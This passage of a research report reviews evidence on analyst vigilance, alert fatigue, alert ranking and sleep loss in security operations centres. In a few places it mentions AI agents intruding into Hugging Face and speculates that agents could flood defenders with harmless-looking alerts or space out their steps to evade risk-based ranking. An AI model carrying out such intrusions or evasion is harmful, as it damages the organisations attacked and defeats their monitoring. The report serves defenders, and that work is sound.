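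This decline is more relevant than one among students because the participants were real defenders. But the task used little of their expertise. Guidetti and colleagues count eleven core skills that the US Department of Defense requires of its network analysts, and find that the task left out eight.

Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) then built their own task, the Western Australian Cyber Defence Task, which they describe in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*. It spreads the work over three monitors. On the left screen, participants watch 16 icons that stand for decoy files and report any that start to flicker. In the centre, they rate a queue of alerts by priorities they have memorised. On the right, they watch bar charts that grow as they process the alerts, and report the source of any bar that crosses a threshold.

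The 25 participants came from a cyber security research organisation and a pool of trainee government analysts, and averaged about six years' experience. Each did two one-hour trials. In one, the difficulty stayed at its maximum. In the other, it rose steadily, with flickers becoming faster and harder to see and signals on the left screen increasing from 8 to 16 a minute.

Over the hour, 24 of the 25 participants got worse when the difficulty rose, and 24 of the 25 got better when it stayed at the maximum. Guidetti and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the task measures vigilance. A simpler explanation is that people improve with practice but do worse as the work gets harder, as it did in the first trial. The trial with constant difficulty is the better test of time on task, and it showed no decline in performance over the hour. However, its signals were frequent and its three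 screens kept people busy, so it is weak evidence about how people perform on a quiet night with one attack.

The improvement is still evidence that experienced people can keep up a demanding, varied security task for an hour and get better at it. An intrusion that spreads from one server to twenty may be more like the trial with rising difficulty, so performance could fall because the work grows, even if the team stays alert.

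### Attacks that almost never come

People can miss rare signals in the first minute of a watch, before their vigilance declines. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues have studied this low-prevalence effect in visual search, where people search an image for a target that is rarely there.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) summarises a model in which people searching for rare targets give up sooner on each image and want more evidence before they call something a target. Their ability to tell targets from other things stays the same. An analyst who hasn't seen a real attack for weeks might similarly read two log entries instead of ten before closing an alert, and dismiss an odd login that would have looked suspicious the day after a break-in.

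*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) found the effect in email. Participants each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, when each person received only three. The researchers describe a "prevalence paradox" in which the more attacks a filter removes, the more likely people are to miss one that gets through.

The filter can still be worth using. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and, without a filter, people miss 20% of them. If a filter stops 95 and people then miss 40% of the remaining five, two attacks succeed instead of 20. Those two may be the most dangerous, since a filter is more likely to let through an attack that looks unlike earlier ones.

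Low prevalence is probably a bigger problem in operations centres than in these experiments. Sawyer and colleagues expect real attacks to make up well below 5% of what analysts inspect, but they used 5% as their "rare" condition because an experiment needs enough signals to measure performance. A comparison of 5% with 20% can't reliably predict the miss rate when one item in ten thousand is an attack, but it suggests that analysts miss a larger share of attacks as attacks become rarer.

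### An attacker's pace and an analyst's workload

A defender's event rate counts everything that somebody has to check, most of it harmless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took 320 actions an hour on their busiest day, or about five a minute, but those actions weren't alerts. Comparing them with the 8 and 16 updates a minute in the Air Force experiment therefore doesn't show that the defenders faced a slow event rate. Sawyer and colleagues add that the rate depends on staffing, because a team shares the items between its members.

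In a hypothetical night shift, two analysts receive 600 harmless alerts in eight hours, so each judges one every 96 seconds. If an intruder takes 320 actions an hour throughout the shift and one action in 50 raises an alert, that adds 51 alerts. Each analyst then receives an alert every 88 seconds, only slightly more often, but the signal probability rises from zero to almost 8%.

The laboratory evidence suggests that an intruder this noisy would be easier to detect than a careful one who raises two alerts all night, or 0.3% of the total. The analysts also need to recognise only one of the 51 alerts. If they had an independent 70% chance of recognising each alert, they would miss five in a row only about once in 400 times. In a real intrusion the chances aren't independent, because an analyst who decides that the first odd login is the backup system malfunctioning will probably dismiss the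 next four for the same reason. Vigilance experiments score every signal separately, so they don't measure how often this happens.

An attacker could also raise the event rate on purpose. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", which floods defenders with activity that sets off the software's alerts but that a person would easily recognise as harmless. If the intruder in the example added 1,200 such alerts, each analyst would receive an alert every 31 seconds, and fewer than 3% of alerts would be signals. AI agents could presumably generate this activity with little effort. But a sudden tripling of alerts is a sign that something is wrong, so the flood would have to look like an ordinary busy night. The researchers inferred the tactic from their results and did not test it.

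In the laboratory, each item also leaves the screen after a set time, whether or not anyone has looked at it. In an operations centre, an alert usually waits in a queue, and analysts who can't keep up fall behind, skim, or leave some unopened. Overload may therefore cause delay first and wrong judgements later, and hit rates from a fixed-pace experiment don't measure delay.

### Does the decline happen at work?

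Only some of these participants worked in security. The Air Force volunteers came from a base and the surrounding area, and the online participants were 23 years old on average. Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that software could have found the matching addresses in their task instantly. They meant the task to represent a new kind of attack for which nobody has yet written a detection rule.

The deeper objection, from the psychologist Peter Hancock, is that researchers create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to keep watching something at a pace they didn't choose. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, and point to declines among drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance work. But they accept that people do better when they set their own pace.

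The largest test outside the laboratory supports Hancock on this point. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied 360 experts in England who examined breast-screening images from more than a million women, about 1% of whom had cancer. The experts read at their own speed and took breaks when they chose. The share of cancers they detected did not fall over as many as 200 women's images read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Reading that many took most of them over two hours.

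The experts did recall fewer women for further tests as a session went on, from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. They had become quicker and needed more evidence to recall someone, much as the low-prevalence model predicts, but the drop in recalls mostly spared healthy women unnecessary tests.

In a Norwegian study of readings by 148 radiologists, the same shift seems to have slightly reduced cancer detection. Over the first 100 cases in a session, false positives fell by 19% and detected cancers by 5%. Greater caution about flagging cases can therefore cause almost no extra misses or let real cases through, depending on how cautious people were to begin with. Nobody has established how cautious security analysts are to begin with.

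Other field studies are few and small. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of real watchkeeping, including the Norwegian study. Wartime radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. In airport security, screeners who worked for up to an hour and could pause when they wished did as well as colleagues limited to 20 minutes.

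Triage from a queue is more like reading mammograms than watching a radar screen, because the alert stays until someone deals with it and the analyst decides how long to spend on it. Klein and Feltmate recall that Donald Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in *Decision and Stress*, expected no decrement for signals that don't disappear. Anyone who watches a live dashboard for a brief spike, or has to keep up with a stream of messages during an incident, is closer to Mackworth's observers.

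The experts in the mammography study could stop when they felt tired, and some presumably did. The study therefore shows that people who control their own breaks can stay accurate for a couple of hours. It doesn't show how they would do if they had to carry on, and an analyst alone on a night shift during an intrusion may not feel free to leave the screen.

### The first hour and the third day

The experiments suggest that, in the first hour of watching, an analyst who has to follow a fast live display without a pause will probably start to miss more signals after 15 to 40 minutes. The detection rate might fall by around ten percentage points, as it did in the Air Force experiment, but that experiment had so few participants that the real drop could easily be half or double that. An analyst working through a queue at a comfortable pace may miss no more signals than at the start, and will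 probably work faster and dismiss more alerts.

In either case, how fast items arrive and how few of them are real probably matter more than how long the analyst has been watching. Halving the number of false alerts per analyst could help an operations centre more than shortening the watch, because alerts would arrive more slowly and a larger share of them would be real attacks.

These experiments don't show how well responders detect attacks on the third day of an intrusion. Mackworth's observers watched for two hours, and no cyber vigilance trial described here lasted longer than one hour. If the Air Force decline of 11 points every half-hour continued in a straight line, detection would fall to zero in less than four hours, which is plainly wrong. Mackworth's curve levelled off, and an interruption could restore performance within the same session. Lost sleep is a separate problem that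 these experiments did not test.

Klein and Feltmate mention one vigil that lasted for days, in which dolphins kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours. That is about half a day longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face. The dolphins could probably do this because a dolphin can sleep with one half of its brain at a time.

Responders on the third day of an incident are also doing a different job from the participants in these experiments. They know that an intruder is in the network, so they no longer start from the assumption that an odd login is harmless. If expectation sets the criterion, they should suspect more and raise more false alarms, whereas the reverse happens on a quiet watch. Most of their work is tracing what the intruder did and deciding what to shut down, and the experiments on double jumps and matching addresses don't measure how well a tired person does either task.

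## Observation of alert fatigue in operations centres

An hour-long laboratory task can't reproduce how months of mostly harmless alerts affect an analyst. This effect is usually called alert fatigue, a term that covers at least four different problems.

Overload means more alerts arrive than staff have time to read. Distrust develops when people learn from false alarms that a tool is usually wrong and stop acting on its alerts. Habituation is less deliberate. Someone who has seen the same alert many times stops noticing it, or closes it without reading it. Exhaustion comes from the job as a whole, and a worn-out analyst puts less effort into every alert, including a new one from a reliable tool.

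All four can leave a real alert unanswered, so they are hard to tell apart afterwards. In 2013 intruders stole card details from customers of the US retailer Target. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that a newly installed tool had detected the malware, and that Target's team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The Minneapolis team may have been too busy. Alahmadi and colleagues suspect distrust of the tool, partly because Target's staff had switched off its ability to delete malware automatically. More staff would have helped if the team was too busy, but probably not if it distrusted the tool.

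### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven operations centres, five of which monitored other organisations' networks for a fee. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The 99% in the paper's title is the share of alarms that one lead analyst estimated were false. The analyst added, "but we still have to look at them".

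Analysts gave the researchers different definitions of a false positive. Some used "false alarm" only when nothing relevant to security had happened, and "benign trigger" when an alarm correctly matched its rule but had an innocent explanation. For example, many companies knowingly run old versions of Java, which constantly set off a rule that detects them. Another rule looked for database commands that attackers insert into web forms, and it raised an alarm whenever one customer sold a type of furniture called a drop table. The analyst couldn't turn that rule off because real attacks contain the same words.

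A more accurate detector won't remove benign triggers, because it is already working as designed. Recognising these triggers requires knowledge of the company. One team puzzled over a surge of network traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new tool without telling anyone. Outside firms find this harder. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, write that their analysts switch between customers and see little of each customer's business.

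The distinction may also explain a puzzling earlier result from Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019). For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, they interviewed 18 people from operations centres, who did not regard false positives as a major problem. People who consider harmless matches a normal part of the job may not count them as errors.

Interviews can't establish how common benign triggers are, and managers helped to recruit the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues has the best count. They obtained 115 million network alerts from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, and the centre's analysts helped them sort the 14.4 million from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

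| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The "unknown" group probably includes false alarms in the strict sense, additional benign triggers, and perhaps attacks that nobody noticed. The data come from one research centre with an unusually open network, so a bank or a factory might have a very different mix.

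The centre's software automatically blocked or handled 45% of these alerts. That left almost 13,800 a day for a team of nine. At one minute each, reading them would take 229 hours a day, while nine people working eight-hour shifts have 72 hours between them. This is overload in its plainest form. No amount of motivation would get every alert read, and an analyst can't be tired of an alert that nobody has opened.

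Even so, the team caught some attacks from very little evidence. In one of the three successful attacks in this period, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. This raised a single relevant alert on a day with almost 25,000 others, and that alert led to the attack's discovery. Another attack accounted for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. In November 2021 an intruder got into a database server through an account without a password and began scanning other machines from it at 03:44. The server set off 1,100 alerts over the next three and a half hours, whereas a typical machine there set off 0.14 in four hours. An analyst cut the server off at 07:11. Overload could explain the delay, but so could a night shift with few people on duty.

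### Why most alerts are harmless

False alarms outnumber real ones largely because attacks are rare. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and it applies even to excellent detectors.

Suppose a detector inspects 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and raises an alert for 99% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 10 real alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about one alert in 100 would be real. To make half of the alerts real, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 10,000 harmless events.

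Now suppose an AI agent tries so many routes through the network that the day includes 1,000 malicious events. Ten of them get the agent further in, and the other 990 fail.

| | Quiet day | Day with a persistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 10 | 1,000 |
| Alerts on malicious events | 10 | 990 |
| Alerts on harmless events | 1,000 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1% | 50% |
| Alerts on the ten important events | 10 | 10 |
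| Their share of all alerts | 1% | 0.5% |

On the second day, an analyst who opens alerts at random will find a real one almost immediately, which might restore some trust in the detector. But there are nearly twice as many alerts to read. To contain the agent, a responder needs the ten alerts that show where it has got to, and those now make up half as large a share of the total.

The example also assumes that analysts care about failed attacks. Yang and colleagues found that 97% of the alerts on failed attacks came from scans, in which someone checks many machines for a way in. Any network open to the internet is scanned constantly, and analysts have good reason to ignore most of these alerts. The intruder of November 2021 had scanned the centre's network on five days in the previous month, setting off five alerts, none of which looked unusual enough to act on. An agent's failed attempts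 are a more useful warning when they come from a machine inside the network, where failed attempts should be much rarer.

### What false alarms do to trust

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises several laboratory experiments in which researchers told participants that a warning system was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Participants followed its alarms at roughly those rates. Participants who could not check the alarms tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them.

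Misses affect trust differently from false alarms, because they give people a reason to look for trouble themselves when no alarm sounds, rather than a reason to respond less when one does. In Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's 2007 experiment with 32 students, misses seemed to change only how far people relied on the absence of an alarm, while false alarms reduced both this reliance and their response to alarms. Some independent searching is useful in an operations centre. Of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 11 agreed that they sometimes relied on experience and intuition to find attacks instead of watching alerts.

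The 2023 experiment varied the share of false alarms in a security task. Its 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university, acted as junior analysts and judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

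The median participant caught 83% of the real attacks in the first group and 86% in the second, so the extra false alarms made no clear difference to detection. But the second group took 40% longer, and only 33% of the alarms its median participant escalated were real, compared with 80% in the first group.

Most of that drop again comes from the base rate rather than from worse judgement. The medians imply that people in the first group escalated around 21% of false alarms. If they had escalated at the same rates with the second group's seven real and 43 false alarms, only about 39% of their escalations would have been real. The remaining difference, from 39% to 33%, is small.

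The participants with more false alarms also slowed down, whereas alert fatigue should make people hurry. They were new to the system, received no feedback on their answers, and worked for only about an hour. The experiment therefore shows how novices behave before alert fatigue has had time to develop. The second group also saw only seven attacks each, so a moderate drop in detection could easily have gone unnoticed. Attacks are far rarer in practice, and rarity alone makes people miss more of them.

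Analysts with years of experience describe distrust. One incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that he couldn't have much respect for a commercial product that raised an alarm without giving a reason. Analysts had more confidence in rules they wrote themselves that combined evidence from several sources. This suggests that analysts distrust particular tools, so a centre could restore some trust by fixing or removing the worst ones. It isn't clear from the interviews whether analysts miss fewer attacks with the tools they respect.

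### Too many alerts, or the same ones too often?

Hospitals record what clinicians do with each alert, so researchers can analyse years of responses. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used such records to compare overload and habituation as possible causes of alert fatigue. They studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at family clinics in and around New York, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

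Each additional reminder per visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept a reminder, so two more would roughly halve that likelihood. It fell by another 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Seeing more patients made no difference. The number of alerts a clinician faced at one time seems to have mattered more than the amount of work over a year.

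To test for habituation, the researchers tracked how 46 clinicians responded to six new reminders. If clinicians got used to a reminder, acceptance should have started high and then fallen, but it did not. The test could have missed habituation, because the clinics had used the same records system since 2003, and clinicians who receive thousands of reminders a year may already have learned to dismiss new ones on sight. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate to those alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

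The effect of repeats could have several causes. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts that add to overload, but a doctor who dismisses a vaccination reminder for the fourth time may also have stopped trusting it, got used to it, or remembered that the patient refused. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, but nobody checked which dismissals were mistakes, so we don't know how many of the rest they were right to reject.

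Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and found evidence of habituation that was absent from the New York records. The doctors described failing to see alerts, recognising them by colour or layout without reading them, and clicking them away like "whack-a-mole". Some became more careful after an error, then slipped back. Many didn't feel fatigued when they dismissed alerts this way, and some found even a quickly dismissed alert a useful reminder, but a count of dismissed alerts wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

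Most of the other hospital evidence also suggests that frequent alerts burden staff. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerting, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some staff had turned alarms off. In a British study cited by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and dismissed more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. Busier wards might explain both differences.

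Security research has little comparable data on behaviour. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a real problem in 83% of cases, but seldom gave a correct justification. They may have had expertise that they couldn't put into words, or they may have relied on habits that work for familiar alarms. Intruders have an incentive to make attacks resemble familiar false alarms, and testing the employees with such an attack would distinguish between these explanations.

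### Boredom and ticket counts

Researchers who took jobs in operations centres reported exhaustion as their main finding. *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes their four years of fieldwork at two universities and three companies. An anthropologist trained computer science students to observe their surroundings, and the students then worked as analysts. They had expected urgent detective work but found the job boring.

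The first student was burnt out within weeks. He handled at least 15 malware alerts a day and spent about ten minutes on each, searching separate logs to find out which machine was involved and who used it. That is far fewer than 13,800, so overload can't explain his burnout. Analysts also had to follow fixed procedures, lacked access to the systems they needed to investigate, and worked for managers who counted closed tickets.

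Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues had earlier drawn a similar conclusion in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, based on six months at one company, and found that it also fitted notes from a university centre. In their account, managers give little authority to analysts with limited skills. Those analysts then do only routine work, learn nothing from it and remain too inexperienced for more authority. Burnout eventually leads to poor judgement and resignations.

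The fieldwork describes in detail how this happens, but it covers only five centres and includes no count of missed attacks. It also points to a cause of careless triage other than fatigue. Analysts whose managers count closed tickets gain nothing from spending an hour on a doubtful one. At outside firms, Alahmadi and colleagues found the opposite pressure. Analysts there passed doubtful alarms to customers because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. This reduces the firms' risk of blame but gives customers more alarms to read.

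The students and analysts built a simple tool that collected the basic facts about each malware alert, which cut the task from ten minutes to ten seconds. The manager then told a compliance officer with little technical background to handle malware alerts too, and the team had to redesign the tool so that he could use it. The time saved by automation doesn't necessarily go to rest or more careful investigation.

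### Tuning, grouping and ranking alerts

Operations centres usually respond to excess alerts by changing the rules that produce them, combining related alerts, or listing the most suspicious first. Each remedy reduces what people have to read but can also hide an attack.

Tuning means narrowing a rule or exempting activity known to be harmless. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) discusses the view that the alternative, using software to sort bad alerts after they arrive, is an "end of pipe" solution that does not address their source. Broad exemptions are risky. If the manufacturer's analysts had grown tired of harmless alerts from the backup account and exempted it, the Saturday-morning login would have raised no alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists blanket suppression as one way overwhelmed analysts cope, and warns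 that capable attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

At the supercomputing centre, average daily alerts fell from about 135,000 before the autumn of 2020 to 25,000 afterwards, when the centre had better rules. An outbreak of scanning had inflated the earlier figure, so the rules explain only part of the fall. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many attacks the old rules would have caught and the new ones missed. Tuning can also mean adding a rule. After an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without setting off a network alert, the centre wrote a rule to detect mining. It later caught the internal culprit through a single alert from that rule, among 25,000 alerts.

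Yang and colleagues measured how much information can be lost when alerts are grouped. The centre's software combined an attacker's scans into a single summary alert, which often omitted the addresses of the machines scanned. When the researchers restored the missing details from other logs, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million, and the number of identifiable targets rose from about 18,000 to 69,000. The summaries had spared analysts a great deal of reading, but anyone who relied on them would have missed almost three-quarters of the targets. Responders need the full list to determine what an intruder has touched. The software could attach it to the summary and still spare analysts most of the reading.

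Ranking alerts by risk is the most thoroughly tested way to reduce alert fatigue. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored alerts on five features, including their severity label, how many other alerts the same machine had raised at around the same time, and how many different kinds of alert it had raised. They tested the scores on eight sets of alerts in which they knew which alerts came from an attack, and set the feature weights for each test using only the other sets. On a scale where 0.5 is a random order and 1 is perfect, the combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

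The difference is large for a team that can read only the top tenth of its alerts. These are the results for the two sets in which real alerts were rarest:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 9,186 | 1,819 |
| Alerts from the attack | 44 | 51 |
| Attack alerts in the top tenth, ranked by severity | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| Attack alerts in the top tenth, combined score | 43 | 50 |
| Real share of the top tenth, combined score | 5% | 27% |

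In the second set, analysts who skim by severity would have done little better than chance, since a random tenth of the alerts would have included about five of the 51. With the combined score, they would have missed one attack alert in each set, which rarely matters when the same attack raised dozens of others.

These tests ran software on recorded alerts and involved no analysts. Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users. The best version of the score also uses alerts that arrive later, which delays ranking by about half an hour. That delay is long if an intruder can steal data in 72 minutes. When Uetz and colleagues restricted the score to earlier alerts, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.75. Ranking also doesn't help if the software then fails to alert anyone, as may have happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

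An AI agent that tries dozens of methods on one server in an hour would probably rise to the top of such a list, since many different alerts close together produce a high score. Uetz and colleagues expect informed attackers to leave longer gaps between steps, or to launch a conspicuous attack elsewhere as a distraction. An agent that doesn't tire would lose little except time by spreading out its steps. Even without evasion, an attack that raises a single alert, like the cryptocurrency mining at the supercomputing centre, would not rank higher under a score based on volume and variety, and might end up in the nine-tenths that nobody reads. Four of the 11 successful attacks there between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert, and the centre learned of them from users and other sources.

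## Lost sleep and long operations

Ranking alerts better does little to help a responder who is short of sleep. Psychologists have studied sleep loss since the 1890s, mostly by keeping healthy young adults awake in laboratories and testing them. Research on fatigue in cyber workers is much newer, and much of it relies on workers' own reports of how they feel.

### Two weeks of short nights

In the best-known experiment on repeated short nights, 34 healthy adults lived in a laboratory for 20 days. The researchers first let everyone sleep normally, then randomly assigned them to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005, *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*). Every two hours during the day, participants spent ten minutes responding as quickly as possible to signals. A response that took half a second or more counted as a lapse.

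People with eight hours in bed rarely lapsed. The other two groups lapsed more often day after day. By the end, the four-hour group performed almost as badly as 13 men in a companion experiment did in the daytime during 88 hours without sleep.

The researchers write in their summary that sleeping six hours a night or less can impair performance as much as two nights without sleep. *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, an article by the scheduling company Soon, points out that only the four-hour group became that impaired. The six-hour group performed as badly as people who had gone one night without sleep.

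Lapses depended less on total sleep lost than on the time people spent awake past a daily limit, which the researchers estimated at 15.84 hours. Someone who spends four hours in bed each night is awake for 20 hours a day, about 4.2 hours past the limit, which adds up to 58 hours over two weeks. With six hours in bed, the total is 30 hours. Someone awake for 88 hours without a break goes 72 hours past the limit. Ranking the groups by these totals gives the same order as ranking them by lapses. The limit is an average, and it varied between people with a standard deviation of 3.58 hours.

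Sleep loss barely impairs some people. *Interindividual differences in attentional vulnerability moderate cognitive performance during sleep restriction*, a study of 15 young men, found that lapses of attention changed significantly only among the more vulnerable participants. *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin, 2004) presents evidence that this vulnerability is a lasting trait. A responder who coped well with one all-night incident may therefore cope well with the next.

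*Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues, 2003) tested even shorter nights, giving 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for a week. Lapses rose steadily in the three-hour group. According to Soon, the five- and seven-hour groups slowed down at first and then seemed to level off, whereas Van Dongen's participants kept getting worse for two weeks. That disagreement matters less for a three-day intrusion than for months of incidents worked on six hours a night, because a responder who gets about three hours a night is in the range where performance clearly kept falling.

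The effect also appears outside sleep laboratories. *Neural indicators of sleep loss and sleep propensity in male military trainees* compared a normal week, in which trainees slept 7.4 hours a night, with a week of training in which they slept 5.4. The trainees had more lapses of attention and reacted more slowly in the training week. Training may also have worn them out in other ways, so lost sleep may not explain the whole difference.

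### Why people don't notice that they are getting worse

Participants in the two-week experiment also rated their sleepiness. Their ratings rose after the first short nights and then nearly levelled off, while their lapses kept increasing. According to Soon, ratings on one standard scale rose by about one point over 14 nights of four or six hours' sleep, compared with more than two points after three nights without any sleep. The four-hour and six-hour groups gave similar ratings, although the four-hour group lapsed more.

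They knew they were sleepy, but they didn't seem to know they were still getting worse. One possible reason is that people judge their tiredness against the last few days, so by the second week a poor night has become normal. People also have trouble noticing their own lapses. Someone who misses a line in a log doesn't know they missed it, and in most work nobody tells them.

Practice can also hide the decline. In the same experiment, participants did sets of additions and subtractions, and the well-rested group got steadily better over the two weeks. The six-hour group improved less and the four-hour group hardly improved, but neither group's scores fell. Van Dongen and Dinges warn that without the well-rested group for comparison, researchers would have concluded that short nights did no harm. A responder who spends three days learning an intruder's habits may find the work easier on Monday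 than on Saturday, and not realise how much faster they would be after proper sleep.

Other studies suggest that people are better judges of their tiredness over a few days. In *Sleepiness and Fatigue as Consequences of Cumulative Sleep Restriction*, people going about their normal lives gave an average sleepiness score of 11 when they slept too little and 4.2 when they slept normally. Across both conditions, scores rose from 6.5 on the first day to 8.6 on the third. Fatigue ratings also rose, but not clearly faster when people slept too little, so part of that rise may not have come from lost sleep.

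Pilcher and Huffcutt (1996) reached a similar conclusion in *Effects of sleep deprivation on performance*, which pooled 19 earlier studies and found that sleep loss affected mood more than thinking or movement. If a responder complains of exhaustion on the second day, a team leader should probably believe it. A responder's report of feeling no worse than the day before is much weaker evidence, because the responder could feel the same and still be having more lapses.

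### Attention suffers most

A half-second lapse can kill a driver but barely delays someone reading logs, so knowing which kinds of thinking suffer is more useful for predicting how a tired responder will perform. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, by Lim and Dinges, combined 70 articles covering 1,533 participants who had stayed awake for up to 48 hours.

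The table gives the average loss in standard deviations. A loss of 0.76 would move someone from the middle of a rested group to about the 22nd percentile, while a loss of 0.13 would move them to about the 45th.

| Kind of task | Example | More errors | Slower responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | Responding to each signal | 0.76 (lapses) | 0.73 |
| Working memory | Holding a few items in mind and comparing a new one | 0.56 | 0.52 |
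| Complex attention | Ignoring a misleading cue | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Short-term memory | Recalling a list of words | 0.38 | not analysed |
| Processing speed | Repeated sums against the clock | 0.25 (may be chance) | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | Logic puzzles | 0.13 (may be chance) | not analysed |

This would suggest that a responder who has been up all night will struggle to watch a dashboard but can still work out how the intruder got in, though the second part is much less certain. The average for reasoning comes from only a dozen results, which range from no loss to a loss of more than one standard deviation. The tests were also short puzzles that supplied all the facts. A responder has to find the facts first, and could miss one during a lapse of attention.

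Interest in the work may help people cope with lost sleep. Lim and Dinges describe a theory that sleep loss harms performance most on monotonous tasks, because people need more deliberate effort to keep at them. If so, it may affect responders less while they chase an intruder, which is rarely monotonous, than while they read 17,000 log entries afterwards.

*Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* found that sleep loss reduced sustained attention and how alert people felt more than it reduced working memory. Performance fell no more on harder versions of a memory task than on easy ones. These results give little support to a rival theory that sleep loss particularly disturbs the front of the brain, which people use to plan and to hold back responses. If that theory were right, complex work would suffer even when people are paying attention.

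The ranking may also change after two nights without sleep. In the studies that Pilcher and Huffcutt pooled, simple tasks suffered more than complex ones during shorter periods without sleep, but complex tasks suffered more after about 45 hours. Lim and Dinges's analysis stopped at 48 hours, so it can't confirm or rule out this reversal. A reversal would be a concern for responders on the third day of an incident, although those who nap don't go 45 hours without sleep.

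Lost sleep also steepens the decline in performance that rested observers show within 40 minutes on watch. Tucker and colleagues (2009) found this with a reaction-time test in *The Variable Response-Stimulus Interval Effect*. A tired analyst may therefore need relief from a live display sooner than a rested one.

### Holding on to a wrong theory

Suppose a responder concludes on Saturday that the intruder got in with the backup account's password. On Monday, a colleague finds the same intruder on a machine that account can't reach. The first theory must be wrong or incomplete, and a responder who sticks to it will keep changing passwords while the intruder uses another way in.

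Lim and Dinges left experiments on decision making out of their averages because the tests were too different to combine, so the averages don't cover this kind of mistake. The meta-analyses do cover several abilities that people need in order to change their minds.

*Sleep Deprivation and Memory* reports that losing sleep before learning something reduced later memory of it by 0.62 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for losing sleep afterwards. This suggests that a responder who sleeps too little on Saturday and Sunday nights is more likely to forget what they learn on Monday than what they learned on Saturday afternoon.

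Responders also have to compare the new fact with the old ones, which depends on working memory, and then stop what they have been doing for two days. In *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation*, which covers 712 people, sleep loss made participants moderately worse at holding back a response they were ready to make.

A tired responder will probably take longer to drop a wrong theory, but these results support that only indirectly. Holding back a button press takes a fraction of a second, whereas a responder has hours to think and colleagues who may object. Rested people also cling to wrong theories, so investigators should be slow to blame lack of sleep for a bad decision made late in an incident.

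### Five hours at the keyboard

The most detailed measurements of tiredness during cyber operations come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* (Dykstra and Paul, 2018) describes a short questionnaire, designed for the agency's studies, that operators complete before and after an operation. At four NSA sites, 126 operators completed 361 questionnaires over three to five weeks per site.

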